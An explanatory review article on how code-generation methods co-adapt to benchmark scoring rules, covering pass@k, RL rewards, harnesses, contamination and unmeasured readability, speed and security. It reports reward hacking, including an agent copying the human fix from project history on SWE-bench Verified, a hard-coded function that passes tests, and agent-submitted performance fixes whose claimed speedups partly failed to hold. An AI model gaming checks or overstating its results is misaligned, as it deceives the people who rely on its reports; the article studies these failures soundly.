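# Benchmark co-adaptation: how methods tuned to an evaluation's scoring rule neglect the quality it does not measure

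## How a program earns a benchmark score

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a way of scoring the answers. Its evaluation protocol is everything that determines the score (the tasks, prompts and tests, the number of attempts, the tools allowed, and the scoring formula). Benchmark co-adaptation happens when people fit methods to a particular protocol, and protocols to the methods in use, so that scores rise without a matching improvement in what the benchmark is meant to measure. Code generation is the best place to study this because a language model writes a program and a computer scores it by running it. Coding scores also matter commercially, since AI companies use them to promote new models and other companies use them to choose tools, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

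### Unit tests

A unit test is a few lines of code that run part of a program on a chosen input and compare the output with the right answer. Suppose the task is to write a function, `unique`, that takes a list of whole numbers and removes the repeats, keeping each number where it first occurred. Three tests for it might be:

```python
assert unique([3, 1, 3, 2, 1]) == [3, 1, 2]
assert unique([-4, -4, 7]) == [-4, 7]
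assert unique([]) == []
```

Each line passes if the two sides are equal and halts with an error if they are not. A collection of such tests is a test suite, and a test suite is the commonest kind of verifier, meaning any automatic check that accepts or rejects an output. Here is a program that passes:

```python
def unique(items):
    seen = set()
    result = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in seen:
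            seen.add(x)
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

Here is another:

```python
def unique(items):
    result = []
    for i in range(len(items)):
        if items[i] >= 0:
            repeated = False
            for j in range(i):
                if items[j] == items[i]:
                    repeated = True
            if not repeated:
                result.append(items[i])
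        else:
            repeated = False
            for j in range(i):
                if items[j] == items[i]:
                    repeated = True
            if not repeated:
                result.append(items[i])
    return result
```

Two programs, one clear and one tangled, look for repeats in a list of numbers. The clear program goes through the list once and keeps a set of the numbers it has already seen. A lookup in a set takes about the same time however large the set is, so doubling the list roughly doubles the running time. The tangled program compares every number with all the numbers before it, which takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons for a list of n numbers. On 100,000 numbers, the clear program makes 100,000 lookups and the tangled program makes about five billion comparisons. The tangled program's innermost line is also nested four levels deep, and the same six lines needlessly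 appear twice, once for negative numbers and once for the rest. Anyone who later changes what counts as a repeat has to find both copies.

None of this affects the score. The longest list in the tests has five numbers, which both programs process instantly, and no test evaluates the source code, so both get full marks.

Pairs like this appear in real model output. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) prints random samples from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, including several attempts at a function that checks whether a number is prime. One correct attempt tries 2 and then only the odd divisors up to the square root. Another, also correct, tries every smaller number from 2 upwards, even after it has found a divisor. For 13,441, one of the task's examples, the first attempt needs fewer than sixty divisions and the second performs 13,439.

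### Functions and repositories

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) divides coding benchmarks into self-contained ones, where the prompt contains everything the model needs, and repository-level ones, where the model has to work inside an existing software project.

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released alongside Codex, is the standard example of a self-contained benchmark. It has 164 hand-written problems. For each one, the model gets the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do, and writes the rest. The answer counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests, of which there are 7.7 on average. Earlier evaluations had mostly compared a program's text with a reference solution, using measures such as BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts shared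 sequences of words. Chen and colleagues objected that a correct program may look nothing like the reference, and they found that wrong programs from their model often had higher BLEU scores than right ones. Tests fixed this by checking only what a program does, so a clear program and a tangled one get the same score if both pass.

SWE-bench is the standard example of a repository benchmark. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A GitHub issue is a bug report or feature request, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after applying each pull request's fix and kept only those that made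 at least one test go from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It produces a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. Two groups of tests then run. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the problem is gone. The pass-to-pass tests passed before and after the human fix, so they check that the patch has broken nothing else. A typical task has about 51 pass-to-pass tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model does not see the tests. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

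In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had resolved 97.0% of a 500-task subset that OpenAI had screened with software engineers, according to Vals AI's leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). OpenAI had by then stopped reporting scores on the subset because of faulty tests and contamination, meaning that models' training data contained benchmark tasks or answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired version of the subset's successor, with 642 tasks, of which Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4%. Because the best systems now fail so few tasks, much of the remaining difference between their patches is probably in qualities that no test checks.

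### pass@k

A language model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a working program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. If each sample passes independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The trouble is that nobody knows p. An evaluator could draw k samples, note whether any of them passes, and average over the problems, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n for each problem, count the c samples that pass, and compute

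pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that consist entirely of failures.

If two of ten samples are correct and k is 5, there are 252 ways to choose five samples from the ten and 56 ways to choose five from the eight failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. A shortcut is to put the observed pass rate of 2/10 straight into the first formula, but that gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 0.672.

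Bias is an average error, so a single case cannot show which method is biased. Suppose the true p is 0.2, which makes the true pass@5 0.672, and the evaluator repeats the test many times with ten fresh samples each time. The estimator of Chen and colleagues averages 0.672. The shortcut, which substitutes the observed pass rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^5, averages 0.594. This curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so an unlucky batch lowers the shortcut's estimate more than a lucky batch raises it. With one success the shortcut gives 0.410, which is 0.262 too low, and with three it gives 0.832, which is 0.160 too high. Chen and colleagues explain the bias as drawing with replacement, since the shortcut in effect allows the same failed program to be drawn twice. Their own formula counts groups of five different samples. Any five different samples are independent attempts, so the fraction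 of groups in which all five fail averages exactly (1 − p)^5.

The error shrinks as n grows, but some remains even when n is more than five times k. An evaluator who used the shortcut and drew more samples would therefore report a higher score for the same model.

The choice of k also affects the best temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a hundred varied attempts are more likely to include one success than a hundred similar ones. Some later methods train the model to maximize pass@k.

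### Where the score feeds back

Developers use test results to measure finished systems, but also while they train a model, when they choose among its outputs, and when they settle the software and prompts around it. The scoring rule can therefore shape the programs.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. This is part of post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes how a pull request becomes such a task. A pipeline separates the human change into the fix and the tests, restores the project to its earlier state, and builds a script that runs the tests. Whether the script passes or fails determines the reward. The pipeline keeps the task only if the script fails on the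 broken project and passes once the human fix is applied. SWE-bench builds its tasks the same way, but uses the results for a leaderboard rather than for training. Learning from unit tests is older, and *CodeMidas* (2026) mentions a 2022 system, CodeRL, that did so. It is now the usual choice. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than fifty papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) recommend running the code as the main reward wherever tests exist, but note that correctness, security, efficiency and readability are hard to combine into one number.

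The reward can be all or nothing, or it can be the fraction of tests passed. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, combine the two. Their reward is the fraction of the new checks that an attempt satisfies, and it drops to zero if any pass-to-pass test fails. An attempt that meets 3 of 12 new requirements earns 0.25; one that meets all 12 but breaks a single existing behaviour earns nothing. The partial credit has a practical purpose. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and training compares each reward with the average of the eight:

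advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. With an all-or-nothing reward and a 5% chance of success per attempt, the rewards are all equal 66% of the time.

The method does teach something useful: after training on 1,700 tasks, the model of Mehta and colleagues rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and improved on all five other benchmarks they tried, including some released after they had collected their data. But when the clear program and the tangled one are in the same group of eight, both earn a reward of 1 and have the same advantage, so the formula favors neither.

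Selection can also happen after training. In best-of-n, a system draws n outputs and keeps the one that a ranking rule prefers. Chen and colleagues tested this with a version of Codex that solved 37.7% of HumanEval with a single sample. When they drew a hundred samples per problem and kept the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token (a word or piece of a word), the score rose to 44.5%. When they instead kept a sample that passed the benchmark's own tests, it rose to 77.5%. Someone using a coding assistant has no hidden tests, so practical systems need another way to rank samples. CodeT, one of the systems that *CodeMidas* lists, ranks programs by whether they pass tests written by a model and whether they agree with one another when run. Published scores sometimes include a selection step. In the launch figures that Kellogg (2025) reposted, Claude Sonnet 4.5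 scores 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and 82.0% "with parallel compute", meaning several attempts side by side. If the ranking rule is a test suite and the samples include both versions of `unique`, the two tie for first place, and the user gets one or the other depending on how the samples happen to be ordered.

Developers also make their own choices, and the largest is usually the harness, the software that gives a model tools and prompts and runs it in a loop. *Pairing Matters* (2026) compares very different harnesses. One, mini-SWE-agent, lets the model run shell commands and see their output. Another, Agentless, takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the patch. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that leaderboards often rank models by name without disclosing the harness, or allow a different harness in each row to get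 the highest score.

A harness's effect on a score is less certain than published comparisons suggest. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects figures from several sources in which Claude Sonnet 4 scores between 64.9% and 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) point out that most such comparisons rest on single runs, and that ten runs of one unchanged setup can differ by as much as 6 points. They tested seven models in three harnesses and repeated identical runs. On the hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one, and no harness was best for every model. Some pairings did show large effects, with one harness trailing by 8 to 9 points with one model and leading by 14 with another.

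Harnesses seem to matter most when the model has little room for context. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of context. Changing the harness to shorten old tool results and respond to stalled work raised the number of tasks the model solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. Training can also make a model dependent on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a 2026 result in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the original models' scores varied far less.

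The programmer Simon Willison notes that one SWE-bench leaderboard gives every model the same system prompt, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out whatever a developer could gain by tuning the prompt. A developer who tunes the prompt and judges each version by its score will keep a prompt that helps the model pass one more task, even if the resulting programs are more tangled.

The same applies to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training. Developers who score twenty checkpoints on a benchmark and release the best one are selecting on that benchmark, even if none of its tasks were in the training data. Mehta and colleagues ruled this out by committing in advance to the final checkpoint and not tuning any training settings on benchmarks.

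## What benchmark co-adaptation is, and what it is not

"Benchmark co-adaptation" is not an established term, and researchers describe parts of the problem under other names. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, write about "benchmark-wide shortcuts". *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) is about "protocol validity", and older computer vision papers discuss the "adaptivity" that arises when researchers keep reusing one test set.

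A method's gain is the difference between its score and that of an earlier version. The gain counts as co-adaptation if it came from fitting the method and the protocol to each other and involves at least one of reliance, neglect or degradation. Reliance means that the gain shrinks or vanishes when the protocol changes but the task does not. Neglect and degradation concern unmeasured quality, which is any property that users want and the score does not register, such as readability or speed. Neglect means that this quality stays the same while the score rises, and degradation means that it falls because of the optimization.

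Reliance and neglect can occur separately. A harness may depend on the order in which a tool lists its output and still lead the model to write clean code. The tangled version of `unique` shows neglect without reliance. It returns the right answer regardless of the task's wording or the choice of test numbers, but it is slow and awkward to change.

Whether neglecting an unmeasured quality matters depends on what people conclude from the score. HumanEval tests whether short functions work, and if people use the score only to judge that, an increase with no gain in readability misleads nobody. But if a company uses the score to decide which model writes better code, it draws a conclusion the tests do not support.

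### Benchmarks also follow the methods

The "co" is there because people also choose and revise benchmarks in response to the methods in use. SWE-Bench Pro V2, for example, has a subset called HARD-51, the 51 tasks that at least two of five model families fail, so the subset depends on which five families were tested. *ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen et al., 2025) automates this kind of revision. It writes new versions of existing test questions and keeps the ones that expose weaknesses shared by several current models.

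*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) adapts the benchmark to a single system. The agents write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After each round, if the best agent solves more than 30% of the tasks, the procedure replaces some of them. It sets the difficulty of the new tasks from that agent's success rate at each level of difficulty, and it favors subject areas where agents have often failed. Because this makes raw scores from different rounds incomparable, the procedure rescales them so that the best agent has the same score before and after the change. An agent with different weaknesses might find the new tasks no harder than the old ones, and its rescaled score would then rise even though it had learned nothing.

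Methods can also come to fit a benchmark without anyone tuning them. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, cite an argument by Dehghani and others that when one benchmark dominates a field, methods that already suit its quirks have an advantage. When people revise a benchmark around current models, the resulting scores also partly reflect which models existed when the tasks were chosen. Such revision is often still sensible, since a benchmark that every model solves cannot distinguish between them.

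### Four neighboring problems

Overfitting, contamination, reward hacking and Goodhart's law all describe scores that mislead. Asking which conclusion the score fails to support helps identify what goes wrong in each. Freiesleben and Zezulka take this approach from validity theory, which psychologists developed for interpreting test results. They write it as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A, and more ambitious inferences need more assumptions.

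They discuss five inferences, four of which matter here. Generalization says that a model will do as well on new tasks drawn from the same source, and it requires test data that are independent of the model, properly sampled and numerous enough. Extrapolation says that it will do as well on other benchmarks for the same kind of task. Conceptualization moves from benchmarks to the task in general, say from SWE-bench to software engineering, and needs a scoring rule that reflects what doing the task well means. A decision inference uses the score to choose something, such as which model to buy. (The fifth, predictability, asks whether the best score so far marks the limit of what any model could achieve.)

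Benchmark co-adaptation is closely related to construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can fall short by leaving out part of the ability, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation, or by letting something else affect the score, which they call construct irrelevance. Underrepresentation can hide neglect and degradation, while irrelevance makes reliance possible.

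**Overfitting.** A method overfits when it fits the incidental features of a limited set of tasks and so does worse on new ones. Zhu and colleagues found an example on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. They used Meta-Harness, a method in which a coding agent rewrites a harness to raise its score, and it selected the best of nine candidates on 30 questions. The selected harness scored 84.4% on those questions, and the original scored 81.1%. On 45 questions that the researchers had kept sealed, the selected harness scored 67.1% and the original 76.9%. If the selected harness had merely been lucky on the first set, the two would have scored about the same on the sealed questions, so it was probably worse than the original. Both sets used the same format, so the harness failed to generalize even to new questions of the same kind. Changing the format as well took away less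 than one additional point.

**Contamination.** Suppose a model's training text includes a published solution to a HumanEval problem, and the model reproduces it. Nobody tuned anything to the score, and the program does what the task requires. But the score is weak evidence of how the model would do on problems it has not seen, because the test data are not independent of the model. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) measures a more deliberate case, in which a released robot controller had trained on the same 50 starting arrangements per task that its benchmark uses for testing. The controller scored 87.4% on those arrangements and 76.0% on fresh ones, a gap of 11.4 points. Before that training it had scored 14.6% and 20.0%, so the fresh arrangements had been easier by 5.4 points. Relative to the fresh arrangements, its score on the test arrangements therefore rose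 by 16.8 points (95% interval 9.8 to 23.4), about a fifth of the reported score. The controller also overfitted in the ordinary sense, but the reported score was misleading because the training and test arrangements were the same.

**Reward hacking** means earning a score by a route the benchmark's designers did not intend. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent could run a command that listed the project's later history, including the human fix. Copying that fix does not depend on memorizing anything in training, and it works on any task where the later history is still there, so the score generalizes well within the benchmark. The failure is in conceptualization, since a high score no longer reflects skill at repairing software. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* finds that such openings are much more common on some benchmarks than on others. Its audit found score-relevant protocol problems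 in 331 of 494 recorded attempts on Frontier Science and in none of the attempts it checked on five other benchmarks. Some of the audited sets consisted of attempts that already looked suspicious, so not all of the audit's rates show how common the problem is.

Reward hacking and reliance on the protocol overlap, but either can occur without the other. Both occur when a developer tunes a harness to search the project history because this raises the score. The gain depends on the protocol and disappears once the benchmark's maintainers delete the later commits. An agent that happens to find the fix in the history once has hacked the reward, even though no one tuned a method to the benchmark. A harness can also rely on the protocol in ways that no one would call cheating, such as working only if a tool prints its results in a certain order.

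**Goodhart's law**, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention standardized tests, which can change what schools teach. A school might cut music to make room for mathematics because only mathematics counts in the rankings. Its pupils would know more mathematics and do well on a fresh exam, without any leaked questions or cheating. The decision inference would still fail, because judging schools by their mathematics results would have changed them for the worse. Degradation is the same effect in a benchmark, but co-adaptation also includes neglect, where nothing gets worse, and reliance. The question of when optimizing a partial measure must harm what it leaves out is separate and partly mathematical.

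### How *Bad Genius* tests for reliance

Zhu and colleagues study harness evolution, in which an AI agent called the Proposer repeatedly rewrites the harness around a fixed model. The Proposer sees the scores and full records of past attempts, and looks for edits that raise the score. Developers usually guard against shortcuts by holding some tasks back. This catches a harness that recognizes a particular question and opens a known document, but it misses a habit that works across the whole benchmark, because the held-back tasks have the same format.

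The researchers' main example is OfficeQA, a benchmark of 246 questions about US Treasury documents. More than half of the questions mention a unit such as thousands or millions, and 95.2% of the unit statements the researchers identified in the documents come directly before a table. An instruction to track the unit of every number is adaptation to the task, because the answer depends on the unit. An instruction to look for the unit just above the table exploits a correlation in the protocol and works only while the converted documents keep that layout. In multiple-choice tests, writing "Answer: X" so that the scorer can read the answer is likewise adaptation, while preferring option C because correct answers often appear there is a shortcut that stops working when the options are shuffled.

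To find such habits, a second agent, the Challenger, proposes changes to the protocol. Automatic checks reject any change that affects the questions, answers, document contents, available tools or scoring. The researchers then run the evolved harness H and the starting harness H₀ under both protocols and compute

gain destruction = [R(H) − R(H₀)] − [R′(H) − R′(H₀)],

where R is the score under the released protocol and R′ the score under the changed one. If the change makes life equally hard for both harnesses, the two drops cancel. A positive value means that some of the improvement depended on whatever changed. When the loss reappears on fresh tasks, the change goes into an archive, and later harnesses may lose at most five points of their gain under any change in it. The whole procedure, CHASE, ends with a single evaluation on sealed tasks.

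The clearest results come from Syn-Ledger, a benchmark that the researchers built with shortcuts in it. Each task is a small calculation with twelve documents, two of which hold the necessary figures. In the released version, those two tend to have short filenames, sit in shallow folders and come early in search results. There are five such features, and each takes its favorable value in seven out of eight of the necessary documents. In the neutral version none of the features points to the right documents. The scores on 208 sealed tasks were:

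| Harness | Released version | Neutral version | Gain, released | Gain, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 81.9% | 15.2% | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve (an existing method) | 93.6% | 18.3% | +11.7 | +3.0 |
| Tuned on the neutral version | 83.0% | 32.7% | +1.1 | +17.5 |
| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% | +5.3 | +23.1 |

HarnessEvolve has the best score on the released version but loses about three-quarters of its gain in the neutral version. The starting harness's score also collapses there, although nobody had tuned it, so the convenient placement of the documents accounted for much of the score even before tuning. The test compares gains because comparing scores alone would have counted this shared collapse against every harness.

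In validity terms, HarnessEvolve's gain generalizes to new tasks but does not extrapolate to a differently arranged benchmark, where the ranking of the methods also changes. This is worse than what Freiesleben and Zezulka report for the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. Models' scores there often drop sharply on newly collected pictures, but their ranking mostly holds.

On real benchmarks the evidence is thinner. In the first round on OfficeQA, the Proposer's harness gained 8.2 points on the development questions. The Challenger suspected that the harness relied on the position of units and notes relative to tables. A change to the search results, meant to test this, turned the gain into a loss of 5.1 points. But the change put the retrieved text into a differently named, nested field and left the order of the text alone. When the researchers also moved the units and notes, the harness's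 score stayed the same. So the harness was sensitive to the format of the results, and the explanation about units remains a guess. Zhu and colleagues also accept that a harness can legitimately rely on a field's name if the tool's supplier guarantees it, so it is debatable whether this was a shortcut.

The code test used 21 sealed tasks from HARD-51. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each task five times, giving 105 attempts per harness. The changed protocol put tags around the issue text and reversed the order of the fields in each tool result. With this change, HarnessEvolve's gain over the starting harness fell from 8.57 points (nine more attempts solved) to 3.81 (four more), while CHASE's fell from 11.43 points (twelve more) to 10.48 (eleven more). The confidence intervals for the differences between the two methods include zero.

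An earlier step in the same experiment is another reason for caution. Under this change, an intermediate harness's gain fell by 16 points on the ten confirmation tasks, though it had grown by 16 points on the ten tasks the Challenger used to select the change. Opposite swings of that size look a lot like noise. *Bad Genius* establishes that harness evolution can produce reliance and gives a workable way to measure it, but shows little about how much reliance there is in coding benchmarks. It also doesn't address unmeasured quality, because it still counts a patch as good if it passes the tests.

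### Hard cases

A model that learns how a repository organizes its tests and which commands run them has adapted to the task. Zhu and colleagues class this adaptation as legitimate, and a programmer joining the project would have to learn the same things. The knowledge may be useless in a project written in another language, but in that case both the task and the protocol have changed.

Hard-coding is different. This version of `unique` passes all three tests from the first section:

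```python
def unique(items):
    if items == [3, 1, 3, 2, 1]:
        return [3, 1, 2]
    if items == [-4, -4, 7]:
        return [-4, 7]
    return []
```

The program is a false positive, because the verifier accepts it although it does not do what was asked. It is also reward hacking. It meets the condition for reliance too, since the tests belong to the protocol and replacing the numbers in them makes the program fail without changing the task. Whether it is evidence of co-adaptation depends on where it came from. One such program may be a fluke, but if training on visible tests makes a model write such programs more often, the method has adapted to the protocol.

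The tangled `unique`, by contrast, is correct. It still works on new test numbers, and the verifier is right to accept it. But a single ugly function cannot establish neglect or degradation, because both terms describe a change. Establishing either requires comparing programs from before and after the optimization. It is neglect if the later model passes more tests but its code is as tangled as before, and degradation if the optimization made the code more tangled.

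The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a much larger example of a correct output whose unmeasured quality is poor. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It was a Lean program of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. According to the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), only one file contained comments, and compiling all the files took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine.

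The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later on four grounds: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, it proves that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. None of the four is about length or clarity. Volunteers then tried to shrink the proof by deleting code that the final theorems did not use. Jay reports that this could remove only about 8%, and that the trimmed version never compiled.

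On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it proves the same five theorems and passed every check. An ordinary 12-core computer can build it in one or two hours. The verifier therefore correctly accepts two proofs of the same theorems, one more than 200 times as long as the other.

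This is not benchmark co-adaptation, because Alpöge was trying to prove a theorem, with no leaderboard and no earlier method's score to beat. An output can be correct and nearly unreadable because nobody has yet worked on making it readable, so bad code from a highly ranked model does not by itself show that the benchmark caused the problem. Adding one missing quality to the goal also does not fix the others. Sernau and colleagues also posted an edition meant for people to read, and it is about 300,000 lines long, four times the length of the compact one.

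## Readability, speed and security: what passing tests leave open

ISO/IEC 25010 is software engineers' standard list of the qualities a program can have. Its current edition (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2023) divides product quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety.

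Unit tests mainly check correctness, or whether a program's results are accurate. In the software quality standard ISO/IEC 25010, correctness is one part of functional suitability, along with completeness (whether the product does everything its users need) and appropriateness (whether its functions make users' tasks easier). Performance efficiency, security and maintainability are separate characteristics. Performance efficiency includes running time and memory use. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, a short guide to the standard, describes security as protecting data so that people and other programs get only the access they are authorized to have. Maintainability is how effectively and efficiently the people who look after a program can modify it.

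*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve generated code, puts readability under maintainability rather than listing it as one of the nine. Programmers must understand code to change it safely, although code that reads well can still be hard to change.

### Readability

The most direct way to find out whether code is readable is to have programmers read and rate it. This is slow and expensive, so most studies use automatic tools instead. A linter checks source code against a list of rules, such as a ban on unused variables, and prints a warning for each violation. Other tools measure the code's structure.

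The best-known structural measure is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It treats a function as a graph, with a node for each block of code that runs straight through and an edge for each possible step from one block to another. If the graph has E edges and N nodes, the complexity is

E − N + 2.

The clear version of `unique` has five nodes: the setup, the loop's check for another number, the `if`, the two lines under the `if`, and the return. Six edges connect them, so the function's complexity is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. Counting the points where the program can go two ways and adding one gives the same result faster. The clear version has one `for` and one `if`, which gives 3. The tangled version has three `for` loops and five `if` statements, which gives 9.

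The company SonarSource introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 as a closer measure of the effort needed to read code. Each `if`, `else` or loop adds 1, and an `if` or loop adds another 1 for every level of nesting around it. The clear version scores 3 (1 for the loop and 2 for the `if` inside it) and the tangled version scores 24.

Here is one more version, which also passes all three tests. It takes the distinct numbers and sorts them by where each first occurs.

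```python
def unique(items):
    return sorted(set(items), key=items.index)
```

| Version of `unique` | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity | Work on 100,000 different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3 | 3 | 100,000 lookups |
| Tangled | 9 | 24 | About 5 billion comparisons |
| Hard-coded | 3 | 2 | Returns an empty list |
| One-line | 1 | 0 | About 5 billion comparisons |

The clear version scores better than the tangled one on both measures, though even the tangled one stays under McCabe's suggested limit of 10. Neither measure works well for the other two versions. The hard-coded version is wrong for almost every list but scores at least as well as the clear one. The one-line version scores best because its loops are inside Python's built-in functions, where neither measure counts them. One of these is `items.index`, which searches the list from the beginning for each distinct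 number.

Neither measure reflects whether variable names are accurate. If the clear version called its output list `seen` and its set of numbers already met `result`, it would still pass the tests and have the same complexity, and a linter would report nothing new because both names are valid, but the names would mislead a reader at almost every line.

Studies of how well these measures match human judgment give mixed results. Kadam cites a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 code snippets, in which cognitive complexity correlated with how long people took to understand the code and how hard they found it, but not consistently with whether they understood it correctly. Across 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions, complexity measures added little beyond length. Language models' readability ratings are not obviously better. On the CoReEval benchmark, they had a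 correlation of 0.25 with human ratings for Java and 0.02 for Python.

It is hard to say how much passing code is unreadable. Liu and others, whom Kadam cites, ran static analyzers (tools that inspect code without running it) on 4,066 early ChatGPT solutions and found style or maintainability issues in 1,930, but that count mixes trivial issues with serious ones. On a set of C# tasks, the correlation between correctness and structural quality was only 0.075. Kadam's own tests of thirteen current models gave a more favorable result, in which maintainability rose as models became more capable, but efficiency did not.

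### Running time and memory

An efficiency benchmark runs the generated program and a reference solution on the same inputs and compares their running times, and often their memory use. On EffiBench, a set of 1,000 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long as the human reference solutions. EffiBench-X extends the comparison to six languages, and Kadam reports that models were consistently less efficient than human experts, with larger gaps in Java, C++ and Go than in Python, Ruby and JavaScript.

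Short inputs can hide a large difference in speed, as they do with the clear and tangled versions of `unique`. Existing benchmarks often have this weakness. When Le and others reran 1,538 tasks from four efficiency benchmarks thirty times each, only 6.11% of the solutions the benchmarks presented as fast were significantly faster than the ordinary reference solutions on the supplied tests.

Timing is also noisy. One group found that execution time varied by 12% between runs of the same program, while the number of processor instructions varied by 0.03%. But instruction counts leave out the time a program spends waiting for memory or a disk.

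GSO and SWE-fficiency measure speed in real software projects, but they change the task to making existing code faster. A low score therefore means that the agent is bad at optimizing, which is different from writing slow code when nobody mentioned speed. In 2025, leading agents succeeded on fewer than 5% of GSO's 102 tasks. On SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks, agents achieved on average less than 0.23 times the expert's speedup. If an expert makes a program ten times as fast, a score of 0.23 means the agent makes it 2.3 times as fast, and an agent that changed nothing would get 0.1. Both results are several model generations old.

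The scores also depend on the machine. Kadam cites a replay of the benchmarks' own expert fixes on four types of machine. Only 39 of the 102 GSO fixes met their benchmark's validity rules every time, compared with 411 of the 498 SWE-fficiency fixes.

Outside benchmarks, few people check whether a speedup is real. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 performance fixes that coding agents submitted to public projects. In one, the agent Devin reported cutting a scheduling function's running time from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. The maintainers merged the change after 1.1 hours, and nobody in the discussion reported repeating the measurement. Only 11% of the fixes included a performance test or benchmark. The researchers then reran 30 merged fixes that came with changes to the tests. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered a smaller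 one, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Ordinary tests do not measure speed, so they could not have caught those nine.

### Security

Security researchers sort flaws into classes using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog that the organization MITRE maintains. Log injection, for instance, is CWE-117. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, found that models commonly write a received message into a log like this:

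```python
f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

If the message is "hello", the program adds a correct entry and passes a functional test. But if an attacker sends "hello" followed by a line break and a made-up timestamp and message, the log shows a second, forged entry. Secure code would remove or escape the line break before writing the entry. Nearly all working samples from every model family had this flaw.

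The two main automatic ways to find security flaws are static scanners, which search source code for patterns that usually indicate a weakness, and dynamic tests, which run the program and attack it. Static scanners need few resources to run but miss many weaknesses. On code from GitHub Copilot, the scanner CodeQL found the weakness that researchers were looking for in 18.46% of samples, while people inspecting the same code found it in 73.84%. Results also vary between scanners. Kadam cites a comparison in which Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of a set of programs and CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17%.

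A successful attack is much stronger evidence of a vulnerability, though a failed one rules out only that attack. A program that does nothing is easy to secure, so recent benchmarks report both the share of answers that work and the share that work and also resist the attack.

BaxBench runs both functional tests and attacks on complete back-end applications, the programs that run on a web service's server. The attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that passed the functional tests.

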